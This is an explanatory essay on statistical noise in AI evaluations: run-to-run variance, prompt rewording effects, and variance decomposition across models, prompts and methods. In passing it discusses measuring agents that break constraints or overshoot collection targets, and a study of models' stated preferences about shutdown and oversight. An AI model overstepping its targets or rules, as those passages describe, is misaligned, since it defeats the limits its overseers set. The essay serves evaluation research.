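An agent acts on what it writes and then reads the result, so a small difference in wording can change what it does next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs in which the model Qwen3-32B, at temperature 0, had to add a feature to the web framework Django. The runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, examined the code more carefully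 and solved the task.

Repeated runs of the same task usually diverge early. For DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding, the median first difference came at token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0, with almost the whole run still to come in both cases. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify the differences, though they did not compare tasks of different lengths.

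### The arithmetic of yes-or-no outcomes

Many agent scores record a yes or a no, such as whether the agent solved the task or broke a constraint. Count a yes as 1 and a no as 0. If the true rate of yes is p, the variance of a single run is:

p × (1 − p)

This is largest at a rate of 50%, where it equals 0.25, and it falls to zero as the rate approaches 0% or 100%. Averaging n independent runs divides the variance by n, and the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times the square root of the result. At a true rate of 50%:

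10 runs: 1.96 × √(0.25/10) = 0.31

100 runs: 1.96 × √(0.25/100) = 0.10

An agent that breaks a constraint half the time could easily break it in three runs out of ten, or in seven. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many runs.

The law of total variance connects this noise to the differences between cells:

total variance = variance of the cells' true rates + average run variance within cells

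Suppose the cells' true rates have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.20, which gives a variance of 0.20², or 0.04. Single yes-or-no results with a mean of 0.50 have a total variance of 0.25, so the remaining 0.21 comes from chance differences between runs of the same cell. Differences between models, tasks and prompts together then explain only 0.04 ÷ 0.25, or 16%, of the variance, and the model's own share can't be larger than that.

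The choice of model can matter even when its share is this small. Suppose one model breaks a constraint in 30% of runs on a task and another does so in 70%. Their rates also have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.20, so the choice of model explains 16% of the variance of single runs, even though one model breaks the constraint more than twice as often. The share is low because a single yes-or-no result is weak evidence of a model's rate. For the same two models, the share rises to 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.021), or 66%, in averages over 10 runs, and to 95% in averages over 100 runs. A published model share is therefore hard to interpret unless it is clear whether the total variance is that of single runs or of averages.

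The share shrinks further when the behaviour is rare. If the two models break the constraint in 1% and 3% of runs, the choice of model explains only 0.5% of the variance of single runs. Yet over 10,000 runs each, the first model would break the constraint in about 100 runs and the second in about 300.

### Sixty thousand runs of coding agents

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary between runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems from GitHub with automated tests for the solutions. They paired each of three models with each of two scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop. They ran the whole benchmark ten times for each pair at each of two temperatures, for a total of 60,000 agent runs. Under identical settings, the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviations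 ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points.

Temperature 0 did not make the scores steadier. For every pair of model and scaffold, the standard deviation was at least as high at temperature 0 as at the temperature the model's developers recommend. Ten scores are too few to show that temperature 0 adds noise, but it clearly did not remove the noise. Temperature 0 also changed the average result. With the nano-agent scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at the recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. A researcher who chooses temperature 0 to avoid noise may therefore measure behaviour that users would not see.

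A benchmark score varies much less between runs than the result on a single task, because it averages over 500 tasks. With the other scaffold, R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. In five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so about 37% of tasks had both successes and failures. A standard deviation of 1.5 points in the overall score implies an average run variance of 500 × 0.015², or about 0.11, on each task. The total variance of single-attempt results is 0.344 × 0.656, or about 0.23, so about half of it comes from chance. This estimate is rough because it is based on only ten scores.

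At the median noise level, a researcher would need to run the whole benchmark about 9 times per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points, and 36 times for a difference of 1 point. Detecting large differences takes far fewer runs. For example, Devstral-2, the strongest of the three models, solved 63.5% of tasks with nano-agent and 34.9% with R2E-Gym, a gap far larger than the noise between runs.

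Repeating runs doesn't remove differences between test set-ups. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that how the computing infrastructure is configured can alone change scores by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models. If one team's machines always allow less memory than another's, this can lower the team's scores however many runs it does. For this reason, version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, uses new limits on time, processing power and memory. Its developers ran the tasks with far more resources than needed, then chose limits that did not affect the results.

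### Variation between tasks and between runs

Chance does not contribute equally on every benchmark. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured its contribution with the intraclass correlation coefficient, calculated for one model at a time:

intraclass correlation = variance between tasks ÷ (variance between tasks + variance between runs)

A value near 1 means that the outcome depends almost entirely on the task, and a value near 0 means that it depends almost entirely on chance. The coefficient is not a model share, because the model stays the same throughout. Mustahsan and colleagues used GAIA, which has three levels of questions that require reasoning and tools, and 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. They ran each question 64 times. Two models with web search gave these results:

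| Benchmark | GPT-4o: accuracy | GPT-4o: coefficient | GPT-5: accuracy | GPT-5: coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 | 22.7% | 0.561 | 62.3% | 0.774 |
| GAIA level 2 | 23.2% | 0.662 | 54.2% | 0.745 |
| GAIA level 3 | 6.6% | 0.304 | 44.2% | 0.629 |
| FRAMES | 63.5% | 0.735 | 77.3% | 0.496 |

Six other set-ups scored between 0.617 and 0.713 on FRAMES. Chance therefore accounted for between about 25% and 70% of the variance, depending on the model and benchmark.

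Mustahsan and colleagues interpret the 0.304 on GAIA level 3 as a sign that GPT-4o behaved inconsistently, but the coefficient can also be low because results differ little between tasks. GPT-4o failed nearly all of these questions, so its results varied little between tasks or between runs. Its variance was 0.019 between tasks and about 0.044 between runs, compared with 0.160 and about 0.094 for GPT-5 (the between-run figures are calculated from the coefficients). GPT-5 varied roughly twice as much from run to run and still had twice the coefficient, because its success depended much more on the question. A rare form of goal pursuit could produce a low coefficient in the same way, even in an agent that behaves well almost every time.

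The study recommends 8 to 16 runs per question for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning, because the coefficient levelled off at about those numbers of runs. For GPT-4o on GAIA level 3, the coefficient fell from 0.428 with two runs to 0.341 with eight and 0.304 with 64. Much of this fall comes from the formula, which uses the variance of the task averages. When each average covers only a few runs, it still contains a good deal of run noise, which the formula includes in the difference between tasks. The method of mean squares subtracts that noise, so it may need fewer runs.

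Not correcting for the noise can cause large errors. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) tested estimates of how much the gap between two models varies from question to question. With five answers per question and no correction, the error was about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Wang splits the uncertainty of a benchmark score into two parts. Prediction noise arises because a model gives different answers to the same question, and data noise arises because the benchmark contains only some of the questions it could have. Repeating the runs reduces only prediction noise. Suppose two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, always give the same answers, and score 50 and 52. There is no prediction noise, but with another 100 questions each score could easily change by 5, so the 2-point gap is not reliable evidence that the second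 model is better.

Comparing two models question by question reduces the noise because the difficulty of the shared questions cancels out, as it does in the relative error. Wang gives the example of two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. If a researcher treats their scores as coming from two separate tests, the scores must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

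Wang applied this analysis to more than 100,000 pairs of models. Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise, so averaging repeated answers made the comparisons much more precise. The balance depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise dominated at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Where new tasks are available, running them is still better than repeating old ones, but a benchmark has a fixed number of questions.

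### From task success to goal pursuit

These measurements all concern success, and Wang notes that the findings may not extend to other kinds of evaluation. The causes of the noise still apply, because an agent generates tokens in the same way whether it fixes a bug, overshoots a target or breaks a rule. The arithmetic for yes-or-no outcomes also applies to the rate of constraint violations.

The amount of noise may be quite different for measures of conduct than for success rates. Two runs can both complete a task while only one breaks a rule, so a steady success rate doesn't show that conduct is steady. Comparing models task by task may also reduce noise less for conduct. It works well for success because models of similar ability tend to fail the same questions, but they don't necessarily overreach on the same tasks. The amount taken beyond a target also has no upper limit, so one extreme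 run can dominate the mean. The three *BioBlue* trials that ended 10,978, 227 and 131 units above the target have a mean of about 3,800, which is far from all three values. For such scores, the median or the share of runs above a threshold is more informative than the mean alone.

Measuring rare behaviours also takes far more runs. If an agent breaks a constraint in 1% of runs, ten runs will show no violation about 90% of the time, and 100 runs will show none 37% of the time. It takes 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The usual margin of error is misleading here, because it would be zero after ten runs with no violations. An exact calculation shows that after 100 runs without a violation, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

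Comparing models is harder still. If one model breaks a constraint in 50% of runs and another in 25%, a researcher needs about 55 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 2% and 1%, the researcher needs about 2,300 runs of each, even though the ratio is the same.

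## How much does rewording a prompt change the result?

Repeating a run many times reduces the uncertainty about the result for one wording, but it doesn't show how another wording would change that result. Most research on rewording uses question-answering benchmarks. In recent tests, a paraphrase that keeps the meaning has usually changed a model's average score by less than two percentage points, though GPT-5's score fell by about five. Typos and stray characters often lowered scores more, and studies of older models found differences of tens of points, partly because their scoring methods marked correct answers as wrong. Rewording also affects single questions far more than an average over thousands of questions, which matters for agents because agent tests usually contain few tasks.

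### Prompt spread and the number of prompts

The simplest measure of sensitivity is the prompt spread, which is the highest score minus the lowest across a set of prompts. If a model scores 62%, 66%, 64%, 70% and 63% under five wordings, its prompt spread is 8 points. The standard deviation across prompts, which uses all five scores instead of two, is 3.2 points.

Prompt spread grows with the number of prompts, because each new prompt is another chance of an unusually high or low score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected spread is a known multiple of the standard deviation:

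| Number of prompts | Expected spread, in standard deviations | Expected spread if the standard deviation is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 2.3 points |
| 5 | 2.3 | 4.7 points |
| 10 | 3.1 | 6.2 points |
| 12 | 3.3 | 6.5 points |
| 50 | 4.5 | 9.0 points |
| 100 | 5.0 | 10.0 points |
| 200 | 5.5 | 11.0 points |

A model tested with 100 prompts would therefore look about twice as sensitive to wording as the same model tested with 5. Spreads from two studies are comparable only if both used about the same number of prompts. The standard deviation doesn't grow this way as prompts are added.

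Chance differences between runs also widen the spread across wordings. Suppose an agent breaks a constraint in half of its runs whatever the wording, and a researcher tests ten wordings with ten runs each. Chance alone would give the ten violation rates a standard deviation of about 16 points and an expected gap of nearly 50 points between the highest and lowest. To estimate the real effect of wording, the researcher has to run each prompt several times and subtract the variance due to chance, as in the method of mean squares.

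Percentiles are another way around the problem, because they settle down as the number of prompts increases. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, interpret the 95th percentile as the score an expert in writing prompts could achieve, and the 5th as the low end for a user without that skill. Testing every question under 100 prompt templates would cost 100 times as much as an ordinary evaluation. Their method, PromptEval, runs a small sample of the combinations and predicts the rest with a formula from educational testing:

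probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ describes how well the template works and β how hard the question is. If they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and if θ is higher by 1, the chance is 73%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, PromptEval accurately estimated the percentiles across 100 templates with the computation needed for two ordinary evaluations. In the formula, a better template raises the chance of a correct answer on every question. In practice a template may help on one question and hurt on another, so the formula suits averages better than single questions.

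### Agreement between rankings

If a rewording lowers every model's score by 5 points, the models keep their order. Researchers who want to compare models therefore also measure whether different prompts rank them in the same way. Kendall's W does this for any number of prompts at once. With m prompts and n models, it is:

W = 12 × S ÷ [m² × (n³ − n)]

To find S, the researcher adds up each model's ranks, takes the distance between each total and the average total, and sums the squares of those distances. For example, suppose three prompts rank models A, B and C as follows:

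| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Model B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Model C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

The average total is 6, so S = 4 + 0 + 4 = 8 and W = 12 × 8 ÷ (9 × 24) = 0.44. If all three prompts produced the same order, the totals would be 3, 6 and 9, and W would be 1. A W near 0 means the orders hardly agree.

Other studies compare the rankings two at a time with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, and then average over all pairs of prompts. The two measures are directly related:

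average Spearman correlation = (m × W − 1) ÷ (m − 1)

In the example, this gives 0.17. With hundreds of prompts, the two numbers are almost the same. Neither reflects how far apart the scores are, so a rewording that barely affects two nearly tied models can still swap their ranks and lower the agreement.

### Early studies of formatting and paraphrase

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues studied how model accuracy changes with prompt formatting, such as punctuation, spacing and capitalisation. Polo and colleagues report that, in this study, subtle changes to the template moved the accuracy of open models by as much as 76 points on some tasks, even when the prompts included worked examples. That was the largest difference found in a large search, so it is a poor guide to the typical effect. Sclar and colleagues also found that the scores of different formats correlated only weakly between models.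 This is an interaction between model and prompt, since a format that suited one model often did not suit another.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, studied paraphrasing rather than formatting. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo to reword the instructions for ten simple language tasks from the LMENTRY benchmark and fifteen harder tasks from BIG-bench Hard. A team member checked every paraphrase and rejected about 10% for LMENTRY and 16% for BIG-bench Hard, which left averages of 240 and 175 paraphrases per task, respectively. The team then tested up to 16 open models on 100 examples per paraphrase.

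Model rankings agreed poorly across paraphrases of the prompt. Kendall's W, which equals 1 when all rankings match, ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMENTRY tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on the BIG-bench Hard tasks. The model T0pp ranked first under one paraphrase and ninth under another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in an instruction lowered the average performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%.

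For 15 of the 25 tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues found two paraphrases that ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. This is weaker evidence than the values of W, because 175 paraphrases form more than 15,000 pairs, and the most extreme pair may produce very different rankings even when most pairs produce similar ones. The models were also early and mostly small, with 80 million to 15 billion parameters.

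Scoring may have added to the differences, because an answer on the BIG-bench tasks counted as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly. Mizrahi and colleagues considered this somewhat strict but fair.

### Does the scoring create the sensitivity?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from how answers are scored. One common method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options and takes the highest as its choice, without letting it write an answer. If a prompt template leads the model to begin with a phrase such as "The answer is", the probability of "B" as its first word may poorly predict which option it would go on to choose. Another common method searches the written answer for a fixed pattern and misses correct answers in a different form.

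Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates written by GPT-4o. They scored the answers with the usual rigid methods, then had the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the open model Gemma 2's accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini judged the answers, the standard deviation was about 0.5 points for Gemma 2 and ranged from about 0.5 to 2 points across the seven models.

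Rankings became steadier too, as the average Spearman correlations between templates show:

| Benchmark | Models compared | Rigid scoring | Scoring by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
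| MATH (competition mathematics) | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The MATH result helps to identify the cause. Rankings on that benchmark were already stable under the rigid scorer, which recognises equivalent mathematical expressions and so rarely rejects a correct answer because of its form. The correlation of 0.50 on GPQA Diamond is less reassuring. Four small models may score so close together on such hard questions that a few changed answers reorder them.

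A language model acting as a judge could hide real differences by being too lenient. To test for this, Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, and the human verdicts closely matched the judge's. Wording still affected whether individual questions were answered correctly. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either correct under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. For the other 27%, the answers were correct under some templates and wrong under others, and on GPQA Diamond this share was 48%.

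### Typos, padding and paraphrases in newer models

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, extended the tests to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, alongside open models from the Llama and Qwen families. They applied 15 kinds of change to six multiple-choice benchmarks. The effect on average accuracy depended strongly on the kind of change:

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
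|---|---|---|
| None (original accuracy) | 78.6% | 74.0% |
| Paraphrase, average of three kinds | −0.1 points | −5.0 points |
| Typos | −4.3 points | −9.3 points |
| Common words removed | −4.6 points | −8.3 points |
| Extra spaces inside the text | −6.5 points | −4.5 points |
| Quotation marks before and after the text | −1.9 points | −0.8 points |
| Added persona | −1.0 points | −4.0 points |

Paraphrasing also changed the average accuracy of the six open models by less than 2 points when the prompts contained no worked examples. Romanou and colleagues note that this may overstate the models' robustness, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have put the questions into standard language that is easy for other models. In the typo test, each word had a 50% chance of receiving a typo by default, so the drop overstates the effect of an occasional slip.

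GPT-5's accuracy was 69.1%, 68.3% and 69.4% on the three kinds of paraphrase. These scores differ by only about 1 point, so nearly all of the loss came from changing the original wording at all, whichever kind of paraphrase replaced it. The model may have seen the original questions during training, which would raise its score on that exact wording, but Romanou and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is correct, the original score is the unusual one, and a study that compared only new wordings would find GPT-5 fairly stable.

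Some of the results for small models look like formatting failures. The models could reason freely but had to put their choice inside a marked answer field, and only that field was scored. Adding five quotation marks before and after the text lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 43.5% to 21.9%, and from 33.1% to 10.7% when the prompt also contained worked examples. Random guessing would give roughly 20% to 25% on such questions, so a score of 10.7% suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the format, but it doesn't show that the model knew less.

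When Romanou and colleagues split words in the prompts for programming tasks, models copied the split words into their programs. The programs then failed to run, even when the intended logic was correct.

A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This includes any swap, even between two models with nearly equal scores. Without worked examples, the average Spearman correlation with the original ranking was between 0.63 and 0.67 for padding with quotation marks or line breaks, and between 0.87 and 0.91 for split words or spaces around punctuation.

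### Stable averages and unstable answers

Romanou and colleagues also split the variance of each model's right and wrong answers into three parts:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between versions of the same question + variance between runs

The researchers ran each version of each question only once, so they couldn't separate the effect of changing the prompt from chance variation between runs. They therefore describe their estimate for prompt changes as an upper bound. It was roughly half of the variance for most open models and more than about 25% for the two commercial ones. Prompt changes accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, but question difficulty mattered more on the other four benchmarks.

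A share of one half seems to conflict with changes of one or two points in average accuracy, but both can be true. In the invented example below, 1 is a correct answer and 0 a wrong one:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Question 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Question 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

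Every version of the prompt scores 50%, so the prompt spread is zero. But the wording changes which questions the model answers correctly. The variance within questions is 0.25 for the two middle questions and 0 for the others. The average is 0.125, so the wording accounts for half of the total variance of 0.25.

The number of tasks determines how much of this instability reaches the final score. Claude Opus 4.5 answered about 77% of questions correctly across all versions, which implies a total variance of about 0.18. A quarter of that is 0.044 per question. If the effects on different questions are independent, the standard deviation of the average score across wordings is:

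1,000 questions: √(0.044/1,000) = 0.007, or 0.7 points

10 questions: √(0.044/10) = 0.066, or 6.6 points

1 question: √0.044 = 0.21, or 21 points

An agent study with ten scenarios could therefore be much more sensitive to wording than a benchmark with thousands of questions, even if the model reacts to each prompt in the same way. Averaging over tasks would not remove an effect that shifts every result in the same direction, such as the effect of a phrase that makes the model more cautious on every task.

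These results show that, for models released by 2025, rigid scoring can greatly exaggerate sensitivity to wording, and average accuracy on ordinary paraphrases is usually stable. Some sensitivity is real, however, because people who judged answers by their meaning still found that results on individual questions changed. Scoring alone probably doesn't explain the accuracy lost to typos either, since a model as capable as Claude Opus 4.5 should rarely fail to name an option. Step-by-step reasoning reduced that model's average loss only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points across three kinds of damage to the words.

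The share of variance due to wording alone is still uncertain because Romanou and colleagues did not repeat their runs. They also did not score the answers by meaning, so it is unclear how much of GPT-5's loss is real. Both commercial models have since had successors, so the effect sizes may have changed.

### Separating purpose from phrasing

A stable answer is only useful if the model also responds to changes that matter. A model that gave the same answer to every question would be perfectly insensitive to wording. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, therefore vary what users want as well as how they phrase it, and divide the variance of the answers into three shares:

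- Purpose sensitivity is the share due to differences between purposes, such as asking about the tax on a different income.
- Articulation sensitivity is the share due to different phrasings of the same purpose.
- Model uncertainty is the share due to different answers to exactly the same prompt.

The three shares add up to 1. In an agent test, articulation sensitivity would measure the effect of rewording the prompt, and purpose sensitivity would measure the effect of reframing it. Unlike Romanou and colleagues, Kunievsky and Evans collected many answers to each prompt, so they could separate the effect of chance from the effect of wording.

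They wrote 15 everyday questions with numerical answers, such as how many trucks to rent for a given number of boxes. To get natural paraphrases, they had GPT-4o-mini translate each question through two other languages and back into English, then check that the request was still the same. They generated 500 paraphrases per question and kept the 50 that differed most. For each question, they combined these 50 phrasings with three values of the key number and collected 50 answers per prompt, which gave 7,500 answers per model. They tested five open Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

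Chance was the largest source of variance for every model, partly because the questions left a lot open. For example, one model estimated delivery times by assuming 5 to 10 minutes per stop, while another used a distance and an average speed. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, generally had the highest purpose sensitivity, but it was also slightly more sensitive to phrasing than the smaller models.

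A model that is barely affected by phrasing may also ignore changes in the task. In the truck question, phrasing explained only about 0.4% of the variance in Llama 3.1 8B's answers, but the model also recommended about the same number of trucks when there were more boxes to move. The 70B model reacted more to the phrasing but also adjusted its answer to the number of boxes. Kunievsky and Evans therefore divide purpose sensitivity by the sum of purpose and articulation sensitivity. On this measure, the 70B model scored highest in four of the five subject areas, often by a modest margin.

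The same method could test an agent that has to collect a stated number of units, but the shares would depend on the targets the researcher chose. Suppose an agent stops at its target on average, with a variance of 25 between phrasings and 100 between runs. With targets of 90, 100 and 110 units, the variance between targets is 67, and phrasing accounts for 25 ÷ 192, or 13%, of the total. With targets of 50, 100 and 150, the variance between targets is 1,667, and phrasing's share drops to 1.4%. The agent is equally sensitive to phrasing in both cases, so the phrasing variance itself is easier to compare between studies than its share of the total.

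### From accuracy to judgement and conduct

In accuracy tests, unlike in goal pursuit, each question has a correct answer, and training pushes a model towards that answer however the question is worded. Wording might matter more when several responses are acceptable or when the model has to weigh a goal against a rule. The effect of wording on accuracy is therefore weak evidence of its effect on conduct.

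In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) paraphrased the situations in BBQ, a question set that tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes. They used five kinds of rewording, such as swapping synonyms, adopting a formal style or writing in African American English. They tested nine open models with up to 12 billion parameters. On average, the paraphrases changed each model's accuracy on BBQ by at most 1.2% of its original value.

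Accuracy on some topics shifted by more than the averages, in both directions. When the paraphrases switched between active and passive voice, the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B fell by 7.3% on questions about disability and rose by 3.1% on questions about sexual orientation. On abstract algebra questions from MMLU, the same kind of change lowered its accuracy by nearly 12%. These results call for caution because the automatic check on the paraphrases worked worst for changes of voice. Human annotators found that only 43% of the voice changes it accepted met their standards, so some paraphrases may have changed more than the voice.

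Adding irrelevant text to a prompt can shift a model's moral judgements. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short stories before moral questions. The stories were pleasant (such as a picnic), neutral (such as getting ready for work) or unpleasant (such as a foul smell). They measured the probability that the model would choose an action that follows a common moral rule over one that breaks it. Unlike a paraphrase, this method adds text without changing the wording of the question.

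The largest effect was in a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. In situations with a clearly better option, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories lowered its probability of following the rule by more than 30 points on average. But every kind of story lowered it, including the pleasant ones. When Shaw and colleagues compared unpleasant stories with neutral ones, the largest drop in any model was a little over 10 points, so much of the 30-point effect seems to come from adding any story. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not consistently reduce the effect, and step-by-step reasoning reduced it but did not remove it.

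The stories affected GPT-4.1, the largest model in the study, less than the other models. On the two benchmarks that asked it to judge other people's behaviour, they caused no significant change in its answers. On the third, where it chose an action itself, unpleasant stories lowered its probability of following the rule in the clear-cut situations. The other three models had only 3 to 4 billion parameters, so the study provides little evidence about how common large shifts are in stronger models.

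Shaw and colleagues also cite audits of moral, cultural and political tests in which small changes to the order, wording or labels of the answers affected the results. By their account, Moore and colleagues (2024) found somewhat more consistent answers when they varied questions about values, although those on controversial topics could still change.

None of these studies gave an agent the same goal in several wordings and measured how far the agent went in pursuing it. Such a test would also need a stricter check on its paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues count a change as keeping the meaning if the correct answer stays the same, and a judge model found that only five of 2,400 of their altered questions failed this standard. An instruction to collect 100 units has no correct answer to compare, so someone has to judge whether each paraphrase allows the agent to collect more than 100 when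 the original did not.

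## How large is the model's share in published decompositions?

Published estimates of the model's share range from less than 2% to more than half. They come from studies that tested several models under several prompts, methods or benchmarks and split up the variance of the scores. The studies scored creative ideas, stated preferences, safe behaviour, cultural values and sentiment about brands, but none measured goal pursuit. They also divided the model's variance by different totals, which explains much of the range.

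### Creative ideas on a single task

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models to list uses for a plastic bottle. They used 10 prompts and collected 100 responses to each prompt from each model. An automated scorer rated every idea from 1 to 5 for originality, and a response's originality score was the average over its ideas. Its fluency score was the number of ideas. The variance of single responses split as follows:

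| Source | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model–prompt interaction | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Several of the prompts reframed the task, which may explain why the prompt share of 36% is so large compared with the small average effects of paraphrasing on accuracy. One told the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, another urged it to think across domains such as art and survival, and a third told it to avoid generic ideas. Average originality scores for these three prompts ranged from 3.81 to 3.89, compared with 3.46 to 3.63 for the other seven.

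Haase and colleagues published the mean and standard deviation for every combination of model and prompt, which lets readers recalculate the shares for only the baseline prompt and its four minor variations: a paraphrase, a formatting rule, a new order and added typos. This leaves out the three reframings, a prompt that gave an example answer and one that asked for step-by-step thinking. The model's share of the variance in originality then rises to about 67%, and the prompt's share falls to about 10%. The model's share rises because the prompt's variance component shrinks from about 0.029 to 0.004, while the model's shrinks only from about 0.032 to 0.028.

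The model's share also depends strongly on which models are included. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 4.06 for originality and GPT 5.1 averaged 3.81, while the other ten models fell between 3.42 and 3.72. Without Gemini 3 Pro, the variance of the model averages drops from 0.033 to 0.016. If the other components stayed the same, the model's share under all ten prompts would fall from 41% to about 24%.

The prompt about the most creative person lowered the number of ideas from all 12 models and cut the overall average from 58 to 20. But prompts explain only 4% of the variance in fluency, because the counts varied so much for other reasons. Under the baseline prompt, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 13 ideas and GPT 5.1 averaged 216, with a standard deviation of 132 between runs. Haase and colleagues note that a statistical method designed for counts would suit these data better. One or two extreme models could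 likewise dominate the variance in a study of overshooting.

Every response was about a plastic bottle, so the model component also includes the interaction between model and task, and 41% probably overstates the model's share for creativity in general. The published 95% interval, from 40.3% to 41.6%, doesn't reflect this uncertainty because Haase and colleagues calculated it by resampling the runs. It shows only how much the share would change if the same 12 models answered the same 10 prompts again.

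### Stated preferences under five methods

Researchers who study the welfare of AI systems ask models which outcomes they prefer, and different ways of asking have produced conflicting findings. Jason Hung, an independent researcher, examined the effect of the method in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, which he wrote during a research sprint in August 2026. He presented 15 outcomes to eight models, including shutdown, the loss of memory between conversations and human oversight. He used five methods, with five repeats of each. The model had to:

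- choose between two described outcomes
- predict which of two outcomes it would choose
- collect points until a cost, stated in numbers, became too high
- do the same with the cost stated in words
- name a rate at which it would trade one outcome for another.

Because these methods give scores in different units, Hung standardised the scores for each combination of model and method by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose model A scores three outcomes at 2, 4 and 6, and model B scores them at 7, 9 and 11. Both sets become −1, 0 and 1. Standardising keeps the order and relative spacing of the outcomes but removes the 5-point difference between the models.

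Every model then averages exactly zero under every method, so the components for model, method and their interaction are also zero, whatever the models answered. Hung reports these zeros and warns that they come from the standardisation. In a study of overshooting, the same standardisation would erase the difference between an agent that overshoots on every task and one that never does.

What remains is each model's profile, meaning how it places the 15 outcomes relative to each other. The variance of the standardised scores had these parts:

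| Source | Component | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats | 0.3279 | 31.1% |
| Method–outcome | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| Model–method–outcome | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
| Outcome | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Model–outcome | 0.0279 | 2.7% |

The model–outcome component captures preferences that a model shows under every method. The three-way component captures preferences that appear under one method and change under another. Hung's main result compares these two:

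0.1963 ÷ (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 0.876

So 87.6% of the variance specific to a model's profile changes with the method, and 12.4% does not. The generalizability coefficient for the profile, with five methods and five repeats, is:

0.0279 ÷ (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348

Doubling the repeats would raise the coefficient only to 0.378, while doubling the methods would raise it to 0.516. Reaching the usual 0.80 would take about 38 methods. With one method and one repeat, the coefficient is 0.051.

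The projection to 38 methods assumes that each new method is a fresh draw from a varied population, but Hung's methods fell into three families. When he averaged the profiles over all models, choosing and predicting a choice correlated at 0.99, and the two cost scales correlated at 0.86. Choosing was uncorrelated with the numerical scale (0.01) and negatively correlated with the verbal scale (−0.29). Another 33 variants from the same families would probably help less than the formula predicts.

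### Testing the calculation on simulated data

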